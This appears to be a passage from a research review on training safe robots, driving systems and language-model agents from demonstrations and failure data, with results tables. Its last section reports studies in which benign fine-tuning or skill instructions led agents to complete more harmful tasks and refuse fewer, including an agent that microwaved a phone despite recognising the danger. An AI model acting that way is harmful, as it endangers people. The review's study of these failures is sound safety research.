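UNIQ reduced the safety cost by 40 to 84 per cent. It also lost 65 per cent of the reward on one button task and 76 per cent on the other. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because the safe runs on those tasks earned much less than the unsafe ones. But an agent that presses few buttons will also meet few hazards, so the lower cost doesn't necessarily mean that the agent learned to press buttons carefully.

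Hoang and colleagues also compared UNIQ with a clone trained only on safe runs, a comparison missing from the SafeDICE experiments. UNIQ had a lower safety cost on both tasks they tested, which they attribute to the clone never having been trained to avoid anything. This is some of the most direct evidence that adding failures can improve on safe demonstrations alone, though part of the difference may come from UNIQ's tendency to trade away reward.

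### Predicting failure on a robot arm

Recorded failures can also train a monitor that checks a policy's actions without changing the policy. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) built one for a Franka robot arm with policies learned from demonstrations. The monitor estimates whether the policy's next action will eventually lead to failure and, if so, adjusts the action.

Ahmed and Begum needed examples of failure to find out where the policy stops working, but collecting them on the arm would have been slow and dangerous. Instead, they built a realistic three-dimensional copy of the workspace from 100 photographs, which took about 20 minutes. There they moved objects by up to 5 centimetres, rotated them by up to 30 degrees, added noise, and pushed the policy towards situations where it was likely to fail. They collected about 500 runs per task, and about 40 per cent failed. The disturbances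 were meant to cause failures, so this isn't the policy's normal failure rate.

At each step, the monitor scores whether the object is in view, whether the scene looks like the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp. A small network, trained on labels for whole runs, combines the three scores. The weight it gives each score changes during the task because the gripper blocks the camera's view when it closes around an object.

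The monitor rates an action by the lowest combined score it predicts from then on, with a slight discount for later steps. If the scores were 0.6, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.5, the monitor would intervene because the lowest is negative, even though their sum is positive. Using the minimum suits safety better than using the sum, in which several good steps can offset a disastrous one.

Ahmed and Begum report that the policies failed when someone disturbed the real task, but succeeded consistently with the monitor. They claim this only for conditions that the copy covers, such as objects within 5 centimetres of their expected positions. "Safe" here means that the robot is likely to complete the task, so the monitor would not flag a grasp that succeeded but knocked over a glass.

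A related study from the same laboratory suggests that some of this improvement is possible without adding failures to the training data. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, built a recovery controller from demonstrations alone. It kept the arm in positions where the goal was visible and looked similar to how it looked in the demonstrations. With one type of policy on the real robot, the failure rate fell from 38–45 per cent to 13–15 per cent on an uncluttered table, and from 40–50 per cent to 16–18 per cent with distracting objects present.

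The two studies don't directly measure what the roughly 200 failures per task contributed to TAIL-Safe. Doing so would require testing the same monitor with and without those failures. Visibility and familiarity are also specific to camera-guided tasks and would not reveal a hazard that looks ordinary, such as a hot pan.

### Labels that blame harmless steps

A method that learns from labels on whole runs can learn to penalise anything the failures have in common. If every recorded case of tailgating happened in the rain, a cost model could penalise driving in the rain, tailgating, or both. More failures from the same rainy days would not help separate the two, but one safe trip in the rain might.

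Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that a bad run may contain good actions and that their method doesn't extract them. Burnwal and colleagues compared OSIL's estimated costs with the true ones. The totals for whole runs matched well on three of the six tasks and only partly on the others. A good match on totals wouldn't prove that the model had assigned costs to the right steps, since errors within a run can cancel out.

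People can also label the wrong runs as failures. On the circling task, Burnwal and colleagues replaced some of OSIL's labelled failures with unlabelled runs. OSIL became less safe as the share of wrong labels rose to 10, 20 and 50 per cent, but at 20 per cent it was still safer than the alternatives.

In *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) use a much cruder rule that needs no human labels. They treat everything the expert did as safe and everything the learner does during practice as unsafe. They use these labels to learn a barrier function, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and limits how quickly the agent may approach the boundary between them.

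These experiments reportedly reduced collisions in simulated navigation, including around walls in places where the agent had not met them during training. The labeling rule makes sense early on, when the learner drives badly, but it mislabels more good driving as the learner improves. The learner also has to collide during early training, which brings back the danger that offline methods avoid.

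### How many failures, and of what kind

More labelled failures generally help. Jang and colleagues tried 50, 20, 10 and 5 labelled failures on the walker, and SafeDICE's lead over the other methods was largest when there were few. Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL with the same four numbers on the circling task, and safety gradually worsened as the number fell. Hoang and colleagues increased the number from 25 to 500 on two tasks. Nearly every increase made the policies safer, and UNIQ benefited the most.

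These numbers look small enough to be practical, but they depend on how many different ways the agent can fail. A walker with a speed limit can break the rule only by moving too fast, so a few examples cover most of the problem. This is roughly why Hoang and colleagues needed only 5 labelled failures for their speed-limit tasks. A household robot can scald someone, trip them or leave a tap running, and an example of one of these failures would teach it almost nothing about the others.

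Suppose one type of accident makes up 2 per cent of all failures. A random sample of 5 failures has a 90 per cent chance of containing no example of it, and a sample of 50 still has a 36 per cent chance. The chance drops below 5 per cent at about 150 failures. Even if a sample does contain one example, that may not be enough for the agent to learn from.

The benchmark failures are also unusually skilful. SafeDICE, SafeMIL and OSIL all define them as runs that earned a high reward but broke the safety rules, like those of a fast driver who ignores red lights. Many real failures are clumsy as well as dangerous. When Burnwal and colleagues included low-reward runs among the labelled failures, none of the methods they tested learned a safe policy on either of two tasks. An agent can do a task badly in many ways, including standing still and going round in circles, so a small sample had too few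 examples of the dangerous behaviour.

Burnwal and colleagues warn that an agent may not learn to avoid a type of behaviour missing from the data. Simulators and model checkers can supply more failures without hurting anybody, but only the types they can represent. Ahmed and Begum's simulated copy of the workspace reproduces what the camera sees and how the arm moves, but the real robot also has to deal with contact and friction. The simulated failures might therefore not include a wet glass slipping out of a well-placed gripper.

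## Evidence from driving systems

Driving is the largest test of learning from safe demonstrations. Companies and researchers have recorded a huge amount of ordinary driving, and hardly any of it contains a crash. Engineers noticed early on that these recordings were incomplete, and they have mostly responded by synthesizing the data that careful drivers don't provide.

### ALVINN and the shifted camera

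Pomerleau's ALVINN, from the late 1980s, was one of the first systems to learn driving by imitation. Its neural network had only 29 hidden units. It took in video and distance measurements and chose one of 45 steering directions, but it didn't control the car's speed, according to *Automating Vehicles by Deep Reinforcement Learning using Task Separation with Hill Climbing* (2017). *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) reports that this network was enough to keep a car in its lane on public roads.

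A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so a network trained to copy one sees few examples of correcting a drift, and its errors tend to compound. One solution is to shift and rotate the recorded images so that the car appears to have drifted, and to pair them with steering that would correct the drift.

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) states that data from the human driver alone was not sufficient. NVIDIA's researchers added cameras on the left and right of the car, which saw the road roughly as the central camera would if the car were off-centre. They changed the steering labels for these off-centre views to ones that would return the car to its proper position and heading within two seconds.

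These images are recovery examples, and none shows a crash. A network can learn from them to hold its lane, but not what happens if it follows the car in front too closely.

### ChauffeurNet

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) of the self-driving company Waymo tested whether a very large number of recordings would be enough. They had about 26 million examples (30 million in the abstract), or roughly 60 days of continuous driving, with no real collisions.

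The network worked from a map of the surroundings, drawn by a separate perception system, rather than from camera images. The map covered 80 metres by 80 metres and showed the lanes, traffic lights, speed limits and intended route, with a box for every nearby vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian. From this map the network predicted the car's path for the next two seconds, and a controller turned the path into steering and acceleration. The map made it much easier to invent situations, because moving a box is simpler than faking a realistic video.

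Plain behaviour cloning handled stop signs, red lights and lane following in simulation. But when a car was parked at the side of a narrow street, the network would get stuck behind it or hit it.

The network could also learn a shortcut. One of its inputs was the car's recent motion, and in the recordings a car approaching a stop sign is already slowing down. The network could therefore learn to stop only when this input shows the car braking, and so never start braking by itself. To prevent this, Bansal and colleagues removed the motion history from half of the training examples, even in the plain cloning version.

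They then made three further changes:

1. **Perturbed paths.** They took a stretch of real driving, kept its start and end, moved the midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction and turned the car by up to 60 degrees. A smooth curve through these points became a new training example. They threw out curves that were too sharp for a car to follow, but deliberately kept those that hit another vehicle or left the road. Each perturbed example counted a tenth as much as a real one, so that the network wouldn't learn to swerve.
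2. **Penalties for bad outcomes.** The collision loss is the average, over every square of the map, of B × O. B is the probability that the network's own car will cover the square, and O is 1 if another road user is there and 0 otherwise. A similar loss penalises leaving the road.
3. **Imitation dropout.** For a random half of the examples, they switched off the reward for copying the recorded path and kept only the penalties.

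The perturbed paths and the penalties depend on each other. A network that has learned to follow human paths rarely predicts an overlap with another car, because the humans never hit anything, so the collision loss soon provides little training signal. Perturbed paths that end in a collision keep that loss active, but they also create a conflict, because the imitation loss rewards the network for copying a path that the collision loss penalises. Imitation dropout reduces this conflict.

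Bansal and colleagues added the changes step by step and tested each version in 20 simulated variations of each situation:

| Version | Approaching a parked car | Starting off course on a bend |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | Hit it about half the time, sometimes got stuck | Never recovered |
| With perturbed paths | Hit it about half the time | Recovered in half |
| With perturbed paths and penalties | Hit it about half the time | Recovered in half |
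| The same, with imitation at half weight | Hit it about half the time | Recovered in all |
| The same, with imitation dropout instead | Hit it 10% of the time | Recovered in all |

Training on perturbed paths clearly taught the network to recover. The parked-car result is more surprising, because adding crashes to the data and penalising them made no visible difference until imitation dropout was added as well. Failure data may do little if the imitation loss outweighs the crash penalties. The sample is small, though, as ten per cent of 20 runs is two crashes. Bansal and colleagues also point out that in some runs the car was approaching too fast to steer around the parked car in time.

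The version with imitation dropout did worse than the one with half-weight imitation when the car ahead was driving slowly. In the two most extreme runs, it tried too aggressively to get around the slow car and grazed the left edge of the road.

These were closed-loop tests, in which the network's decisions determine its next input. An open-loop test compares each predicted path with the one the human drove, then moves on to the next recording. On 10,000 recordings, the plain clone's predictions were closer to the human paths than the final version's, even though the clone drove far worse.

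The team also put the final version in a real car in place of its usual planner. It handled stop signs and turns and drove for long periods without leaving its path. The paper links to videos but gives no distances, crash rates or counts of human interventions, so the test shows that the network could drive a real car, but not how safely. Bansal and colleagues said the network was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning. They expected it to need practice in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning, to handle rare and highly interactive situations.

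### Adding reinforcement learning

Another Waymo team tried this four years later. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. They trained a policy to make this quantity as large as possible:

expected total reward + λ × (log-probability of the expert's actions)

The reward is zero unless the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or of the road edge, and then it becomes more negative the closer the car gets. It does not depend on reaching a destination or driving naturally, so the policy has to learn these from the recordings. The number λ sets how much the imitation counts.

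Lu and colleagues found hard segments using a classifier trained on about 86,000 human-labelled segments. It predicts whether one of Waymo's planners would crash or nearly crash when driving through a segment. This table shows how often each method hit something or left the road within 10 seconds, after training on the hardest tenth of the data. Adversarial imitation is a variant of generative adversarial imitation learning.

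| Test segments | Plain cloning | Adversarial imitation | Reinforcement learning only | Imitation and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.64% | 2.45% | 5.60% | 2.81% |
| Hardest half | 2.71% | 2.20% | 3.66% | 1.76% |
| Hardest tenth | 3.45% | 2.57% | 4.11% | 2.01% |
| Hardest hundredth | 5.79% | 4.21% | 4.33% | 2.59% |

The paper's headline result is that the combined method failed 38 per cent less often than adversarial imitation on the hardest 1 per cent of segments. It failed 55 per cent less often than plain cloning on the same segments. On the hardest half, it failed 20 per cent less often than adversarial imitation and 35 per cent less often than plain cloning. Across all segments, however, it failed slightly more often than adversarial imitation.

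Lu and colleagues attribute the growing gap to imitation's dependence on examples, which are fewer for unusual and dangerous situations. The reward still applies in those situations. Imitation also doesn't specifically penalize a small collision, because a path that clips a parked car can be almost identical to one that just misses it. In a sample of 80 failures, 40 from each method, adversarial imitation clipped something 16 times and drove off the road 8 times, while the combined method clipped something 8 times and drove off the road twice.

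This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully establish it because Lu and colleagues used difficulty as a stand-in for rarity. Hard segments may also leave less room for error, no matter how many examples of them are in the training data.

The safer policy was also slower, which may account for some of its safety. Over all the segments, it covered 88 per cent of the distance that the human had, compared with 97 per cent for adversarial imitation. A small extra reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the policy much less safe. The hardest test set had about 1,200 segments, so the 38 per cent reduction in failures means roughly 31 instead of 51, averaged over three training runs.

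Reinforcement learning without imitation did worse than the two combined at every level of difficulty and covered only 71 per cent of the distance the human drove. In one example, its car slowed down in the middle of a junction and another car hit it from behind. The combined policy evidently learned something about safety from the recordings that the simple reward left out.

In simple situations, plain cloning may not need much help. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) trained a small network on 3.3 hours of driving by an autopilot in CARLA, a driving simulator. The network then drove for hours without a collision, including on routes it had not seen. But it was alone on the road, the simulator gave it the positions of the lane centres, and Kieto says he observed the result rather than measured it. The recordings also began up to 25 centimetres off-centre,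 which may have accidentally provided a few examples of recovery. The result fits the Waymo results, where plain cloning also handled the simple situations.

Gaps in the demonstrations can also stall later reinforcement learning. In *Unleashing VLA Potentials in Autonomous Driving via Explicit Learning from Failures*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with a model trained by imitation, had it attempt each situation several times, and rewarded attempts that scored above the group's average. In some rare situations every attempt scored zero, so none beat the average and the model had nothing to learn from. To fix this, they have a second AI model compare the failed attempt with the human's path and write a report on what went wrong. The driving model uses the report to make a better attempt, which is added to the training data.

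### Unsafe paths close to the expert's

Some newer methods search for failures near the recorded path without first letting the policy crash in a simulator. They are based on the idea that the most useful negative examples are those an imitator could easily confuse with good driving.

*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why distance from the human's path is a poor measure of danger. First, a small deviation can be disastrous, as when a car overtaking another drifts slightly too far to one side. Second, the direction of a deviation matters. Suppose a driver brakes and stops two metres behind a lorry. A plan that stops three metres earlier is safe, but one that stops three metres later hits the lorry. Ordinary imitation losses, such as mean squared error, penalise both plans equally.

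They therefore also scored each path for safety using NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real driving. NAVSIM takes a planned path for the next four seconds, simulates it, and calculates

(no collision) × (stays on the road) × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort)/12

The first two terms multiply everything else, so a collision that is the car's fault can reduce the score to zero even if the ride was smooth.

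Shang and colleagues first trained a policy on a combination of similarity to the human and this safety score. They then used direct preference optimisation, a technique developed for language models that makes a preferred option more likely relative to a rejected one. The preferred path was the best of 1,024 that the policy had proposed, and the rejected path was the unsafe one closest to the human's.

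| Training | NAVSIM score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 82.5 |
| Safety score only | 87.2 |
| Both | 88.8 |
| Both, then preferring the best path over the worst | 89.3 |
| Both, then preferring the best path over a human-like unsafe one | 90.0 |

Rejecting unsafe paths that looked human worked a little better than rejecting obviously bad ones. The policy trained only on the safety score caused more collisions than the one trained only on imitation, which Shang and colleagues attribute to aggressive driving. So the demonstrations still contained some information about danger.

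On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 routes, the full method succeeded on 30.62 per cent of routes and the best alternative on 30.00 per cent, a difference of about one route.

NegWAM, described by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, searches for such paths systematically. It starts with a model that predicts both what the camera will see next and what the car should do, then finds negative examples as follows:

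1. Take a library of about 16,000 possible four-second paths.
2. For each training scene, keep the paths whose average distance from the human's is less than 1 metre.
3. Score them with the second version of NAVSIM and keep those that get zero, for example because they cause a collision or leave the road.
4. Drop any that are within 0.3 metres of the human's path, and pick up to 16 of the rest at random.

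This produced at least one negative example in 85.8 per cent of training scenes, with a median distance of 0.8 metres from the human's path. In most everyday scenes, then, a path that NAVSIM scores as a complete failure lies less than a metre from the human's.

The model learns from these paths in two ways. One is a penalty for getting too close to a bad path:

penalty = 0.9a − d, or zero if this is negative

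The distance from the bad path to the human's path is a, and the distance from the bad path to the model's path is d. If the bad path is 0.8 metres from the human's, the penalty applies whenever the model's path comes within 0.72 metres of the bad path. The penalty is always zero on the human's path, so it doesn't conflict with imitation there. The model also learns to rank the human's path above the bad ones for the scene in front of the camera, so that it can't just memorise which shapes of path are bad.

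NegWAM scored 40.4 on navhard, NAVSIM's test of difficult scenes. BeyondDrive, the strongest comparable method, scored 38.8 when Zhang and colleagues rebuilt it on their own model, so NegWAM's score was 4.1 per cent higher. But BeyondDrive also uses unsafe paths near the expert's, so this difference is weak evidence of whether such paths help. A better baseline is the same model after the same amount of extra training without negative examples, which scored 38.2. The penalty alone raised the score to 39.1, the ranking alone to 38.8, and the two together to 40.4.

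The model improved mainly at staying on the road. Its score for this rose from 88.7 to 94.4 in the original scenes and from 75.8 to 78.0 in follow-up scenes. Its score for avoiding collisions fell slightly in both, from 96.8 to 96.6 and from 79.5 to 79.2.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because NAVSIM has no separate data for choosing settings and Zhang and colleagues report results for several settings on navhard itself. The 40.4 is the best of these, and the others range from 39.0 to 39.8. A rule-based planner they list for comparison scores 56.6.

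In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, NegWAM scored 30.6 overall, compared with 27.2 for the model it builds on. All of the improvement came from easy scenes, where the score rose from 64.0 to 81.7. The score fell from 16.1 to 14.2 in hard scenes and from 12.6 to 10.8 in extreme ones. Waymo's result was the opposite, with the greatest benefit in the hardest situations. One possible reason is that paths within a metre of a human driver's cover small errors in ordinary driving, but not the states a car reaches after something has gone badly wrong.

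Recordings that nobody considers unsafe may already contain negative examples. *SafeAlign-VLA* (Tian, Lian et al., 2026) calculated the time to collision in NAVSIM's training data, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if they kept moving as they were. It fell below two seconds in about 35,000 of roughly 103,000 samples. The paper treated the human's driving in these samples as a negative example and generated a safer path to imitate instead. The two-second threshold comes from collision warning systems, and many of these moments may have been harmless city driving, but a policy trained to imitate the recordings would have copied all of them.

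Adding these corrected examples to the first stage of training raised the NAVSIM score from 87.8 to 88.3. The full method scored 89.1, but some of that gain came from adding reinforcement learning, which gave a score of 88.5 without using the bad paths as reference points.

### Crash reports

Real crashes are the most direct source of negative examples. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration publishes written accounts of them, but these lack the sensor recordings needed to train a driving policy.

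In *The Case for Negative Data*, Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) rewrote 1,400 crash reports, each from one driver's point of view, and put them in a searchable collection with descriptions of ordinary driving. They then gave the AI model GPT-4o a road scene, a possible action such as merging left, and the most similar cases from the collection. The model had to classify the action as unsafe, safe but not what a reasonable driver would do, or reasonable. Human annotators had labelled 1,275 examples, a third of them in each category.

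| Cases the model could consult | Reasonable actions it recognised | Unsafe actions it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 72% |
| Ordinary driving only | 27% | 68% |
| Ordinary driving and crash reports | 53% | 50% |

The crash reports made the model much better at recognising reasonable actions. Without them, it classified 37 per cent of reasonable actions as unsafe. But they also increased the share of unsafe actions it missed from 28 per cent to 50 per cent. For a system meant to prevent dangerous driving, that increase outweighs the improvement.

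The model became less cautious when it was given descriptions of crashes. Patrikar and colleagues think that when the search found no similar crash, the model treated this as evidence that the action was safe. A learner makes the same mistake when it assumes a state is safe because no recorded run failed there. A larger collection of crashes would help, but it would still lack accidents that haven't happened yet. A version of the model that considered several alternative actions before deciding called fewer unsafe actions reasonable, 24 per cent instead of 36.

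GPT-4o is now an old model, so a newer one might do better with or without the reports. The experiment also tested only the model's labels and involved no driving. Patrikar and colleagues describe it as workshop-stage work.

### Staging failures in a simulator

In *SAFER*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) produced failures on a much larger scale. They ran 13 partly trained drivers in CARLA and also made a competent driver make mistakes at chosen moments, such as staying on the throttle when it should have been braking. At every step, they recorded what the competent driver would have done instead. Each failure therefore combines a negative example, which shows where a mistake leads, with a recovery example, which shows how to avoid it.

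The result was about 610 hours of simulated driving with 30,566 collisions. The competent driver counts as the expert here because others learned from it, but left to itself it was still in a collision about once every ten minutes.

SAFER learns to predict what will happen after each possible sequence of actions and picks a sequence that scores well. One part predicts the probability of a collision and learns this entirely from the recorded outcomes. When Qu and colleagues added this prediction to the planner, collisions with pedestrians fell from 20.6 to 12.7 per 100 kilometres, and the share of routes completed without a collision rose from 38 to 50 per cent. This is fairly good evidence that the staged failures helped, because a collision predictor can't learn from data without collisions.

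The researchers later found that the data contained relatively few accidents with pedestrians, so they staged more, with pedestrians stepping into the car's path. They also added more driving by the weaker drivers. After retraining, collisions with pedestrians fell from 8.8 to 5.5 per 100 kilometres and collisions with vehicles fell from 20.6 to 16.0, but the car got stuck in 11.0 per cent of runs, up from 6.6 per cent. These experiments don't separate the effect of the new pedestrian accidents from the effect of having more data.

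The data may matter more than SAFER's design. When trained on the same recordings, DreamerV3, an existing reinforcement learning method, had an overall driving score similar to SAFER's and only 1.1 pedestrian collisions per 100 kilometres.

### Simulated traffic and real roads

How much each test can show about driving depends on whether the car's mistakes affect the situations it faces later and whether other road users respond to the car.

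| Test | Do the car's actions change what it sees next? | Other traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, set situations | Yes | Parked or driving at a fixed speed |
| Lu and colleagues | Yes, for 10 seconds | Replayed from recordings |
| NAVSIM, first version (Shang and colleagues, Tian and colleagues) | No | Replayed from recordings |
| Navhard (Zhang and colleagues) | Only through follow-up scenes prepared in advance | Simulated, with reactions |
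| Bench2Drive, HUGSIM | Yes | Simulated |
| CARLA (Qu and colleagues) | Yes | Simulated |
| CARLA (Kieto) | Yes | None |
| Crash reports (Patrikar and colleagues) | No driving | None |

Replayed traffic can make a policy look better or worse than it is. A recorded car will drive straight into anything that wasn't there originally, when a human driver might have braked. This caused 15 of the 40 failures that Lu and colleagues examined for their combined method. But a recorded car also never reacts unexpectedly, such as by swerving or speeding up to close a gap.

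Simulated traffic can react, but only in the ways it was programmed or trained to. Some researchers have turned written crash reports into simulated crashes, but Patrikar and colleagues say it remains unclear whether these are realistic enough to support safety claims.

Some researchers are trying to bring simulators closer to real cameras. In *Argus* (2026), a policy that learned to drive from simple drawn maps drives through three-dimensional reconstructions of real scenes. A second network then learns to make the same decisions from camera images of the places the policy went. These images show the states that the policy itself reaches, including any that a careful driver would have avoided and that would therefore be missing from human recordings.

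None of these studies measures the effect of failure data on cars that carry passengers. Bansal and colleagues used a test car and Lu and colleagues used a simulator, and neither paper describes the software in Waymo's commercial vehicles. A low crash rate in those vehicles would not show that imitation is safe, because a company can combine a learned planner with hand-written rules that take over in an emergency and choose which roads its cars use. To measure how much simulated hazards contribute, a company would have to compare the same planner trained with and without them.

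## Evidence from language-model agents

A language-model agent reads a web page or terminal output, writes its next action as text, such as a click or a shell command, and then reads the result. Developers often train these agents by supervised fine-tuning, in which they train a general-purpose language model further on recordings of successful runs. This is behaviour cloning with text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* that such recordings contain the right actions but not the results of wrong ones. A recording of someone booking a flight shows them entering a valid date, but not the error message that an invalid one would produce.

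Unlike the robots and cars in earlier experiments, language models have usually been trained on a lot of text about hazards before they see any demonstrations, including warnings about commands that erase a disk. They therefore have more information about danger than the apprentice on Zhou and Li's grid, even when the demonstrations contain no accidents. But a model can learn that a command is dangerous in general and still use it at the wrong moment.

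### Early experience

Zhang, Chen and colleagues let the agent try other actions from the states in the expert's runs:

1. Take a state from an expert run, such as a half-completed booking form.
2. Choose several actions that differ from the expert's, usually by asking the model itself for suggestions.
3. Carry out each action and record the state that follows.

Nobody scores the results. The team tried two ways of learning from them.

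In implicit world modelling, the model first learns to predict the text of the next state from the current state and an action. It then trains on the expert's actions as usual. For ALFWorld, a simulated household, the expert runs contained 21,031 state-action pairs. Adding eight random alternative actions for each pair gave 189,279 examples of an action and the state that followed.

In the second method, self-reflection, the model receives the results of the expert's action and of the alternatives, and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. It then learns to produce the explanation followed by the action. In a shopping task, for example, the model might write that a $30 shirt is the wrong choice because it exceeds the customer's $20 limit.

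The experiments covered eight simulated environments and three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). These results are for the largest model. They are success rates in per cent, except for question answering, which is scored out of 100 on how well the answers match.

| Environment | Imitation only | Predicting the next state | Explaining the expert's choice |
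|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| Science experiments | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| Travel planning | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| Using software tools | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Customer service | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| Answering questions by searching | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| Online shopping | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| General web tasks | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods beat imitation for every model in every environment, by 0.6 to 18.4 points. In online shopping, each method did better with an eighth of the demonstrations than imitation did with all of them.

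The methods also helped on household tasks unlike those in training. The imitation-only model's success rate fell to 63.3 per cent on these tasks, compared with 78.1 per cent for the model that had learned to predict the next state. This fits the idea that expert runs cover too few states.

Comparisons with other methods suggest that seeing the consequences of alternative actions matters. When the model wrote reasons for the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, its success rate in online shopping fell from 47.3 to 25.0 per cent. Direct preference optimisation, with the expert's action as the preferred option and every alternative as a rejected one, reached 53.1 per cent on the same task. This was better than imitation but worse than either form of early experience, and the training collapsed soon afterwards.

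Self-reflection worked best with about two to four alternative actions per state. Larger sets may have worked less well because some of the rejected actions were good: Zhang, Chen and colleagues note that these sets sometimes included other actions that led to success.

All of these results measure task success, and the method has some weaknesses for learning about harm. It records only the state immediately after an action. A command that deletes the wrong folder usually prints nothing, so the next state looks fine and the damage goes unnoticed until somebody needs the files. Self-reflection also always asks the model to justify the expert's action, so if the expert took an unnecessary risk, the model would learn a reason for taking it.

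As with DAgger, the agent also has to carry out its mistakes somewhere, and a live booking site would charge for the wrong flight.

### Imitating failed runs

Developers can also add whole failed runs to the training data. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* with agents that solve computing problems by typing commands. They turned questions from the programming site StackOverflow into tasks with automatic tests, recorded four AI models attempting them, and trained smaller "student" models on the recordings. The table gives some of the students' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of terminal tasks.

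| Training data | Student with 8 billion parameters | Student with 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| 8,100 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.6% | 15.4% |
| 8,100 successful runs by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.5% | 20.6% |
| 2,500 failed runs by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 16.1% |

The larger student did slightly better when trained on 2,500 failed runs than on 8,100 successful runs from another teacher. It learned to reproduce the commands in the failed runs, just as it would have with successful ones, so the failures did not teach it what to avoid.

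The teachers also differed, and DeepSeek's runs were better training material in general. The larger student scored 19.1 per cent even when trained on only 1,700 successful DeepSeek runs, chosen because they contained no error messages. But the failed runs probably came from harder tasks, so this isn't a clean comparison either.

Yang and colleagues think the student picked up DeepSeek's habit of inspecting files and folders before changing anything. In DeepSeek's failed runs, 14.1 per cent of actions came after an inspection of the relevant file or folder, compared with 2.5 per cent in Claude's successful runs. When the researchers told Claude to inspect first, its figure rose to 6.6 per cent and the larger student's score rose from 15.4 to 19.5 per cent.

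In another experiment, DeepSeek's inspection steps stayed in the recordings, but the student was no longer trained to produce them. The score fell from 20.6 to 13.8 per cent. This is good evidence that the habit of inspecting matters. A run can show this habit even if the final answer is wrong.

Training on runs with more mistakes and recoveries did not produce a better student. Among successful attempts at the same hard tasks, the longest runs contained more errors than the shortest, but the student trained on the longest runs was slightly weaker.

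Training an agent to imitate failed runs is risky, because if a run includes a command that wipes a database, the agent learns to give that command. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) avoids this by training a separate model to predict what an action will lead to. The failed run then serves as an example of a bad outcome, and the agent is not trained to imitate it.

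*AgentHER* (2026) takes a failed run, finds a different goal that the run would have achieved, and relabels it as a success if two AI judges agree. This can produce more training data, but it can also hide the agent's mistake. For example, a run that deleted the wrong folder could become a correct demonstration of deleting that folder.

Even showing an agent its own failure can make it more likely to repeat it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, gave small models a record of a failed tool call and its error message. The probability of choosing the same call again from a fixed set of options rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the effect came from having the text of the failed call in the model's context. The largest model tested had only 1.7 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to leading systems.

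### Harmful requests after training on harmless runs

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) measured harm directly in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned several models on ordinary demonstrations of web browsing or coding, then asked them to do harmful tasks. Each cell gives the percentages before and after fine-tuning.

| Model and type of task | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
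|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2 → 22 | 24 → 62 | 32 → 8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, web | 3 → 7 | 14 → 57 | 3 → 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 72 → 72 | 43 → 66 | 15 → 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51 → 84 | 50 → 78 | 20 → 3 |

Every model tested completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning. Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, since an agent must be able to use a website to complete a harmful task on it. Qwen refused more harmful web tasks than before but also completed far more of them, which fits this explanation. Llama's results on code don't fit it, because the model completed many more harmful tasks than before but no more ordinary ones.

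The demonstrations contained no harmful requests, so they never showed a case where refusing was right. In web tests, every refusal by Llama before fine-tuning began with "I cannot". Fine-tuning made the model much more likely to begin with words that start the task. When Hahm and colleagues forced the model to begin its answers with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success rate on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4 to 10.3 per cent. Opening phrases found by an automated search also increased refusals, and they reduced success on ordinary tasks much less.

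After benign fine-tuning, language models seem to keep information about whether a request is harmful but act on it less often. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 fine-tuned models using simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Classifiers built before fine-tuning could still pick out harmful requests afterwards, even in models that had become less likely to refuse them.

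Successful runs can also make agents less safe without any further training. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, turned successful runs of harmless tasks into written instructions and gave agents the most relevant ones for each new request. Across five models and three benchmarks, the instructions raised accuracy on harmless tasks by 10.3 percentage points on average. They also led agents to act unsafely on a larger share of harmful requests, an increase of 10.3 points.

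In one example, an agent initially refused to microwave a phone. Once it had general instructions for using a microwave, it turned the microwave on with the phone inside, despite recognising the danger.

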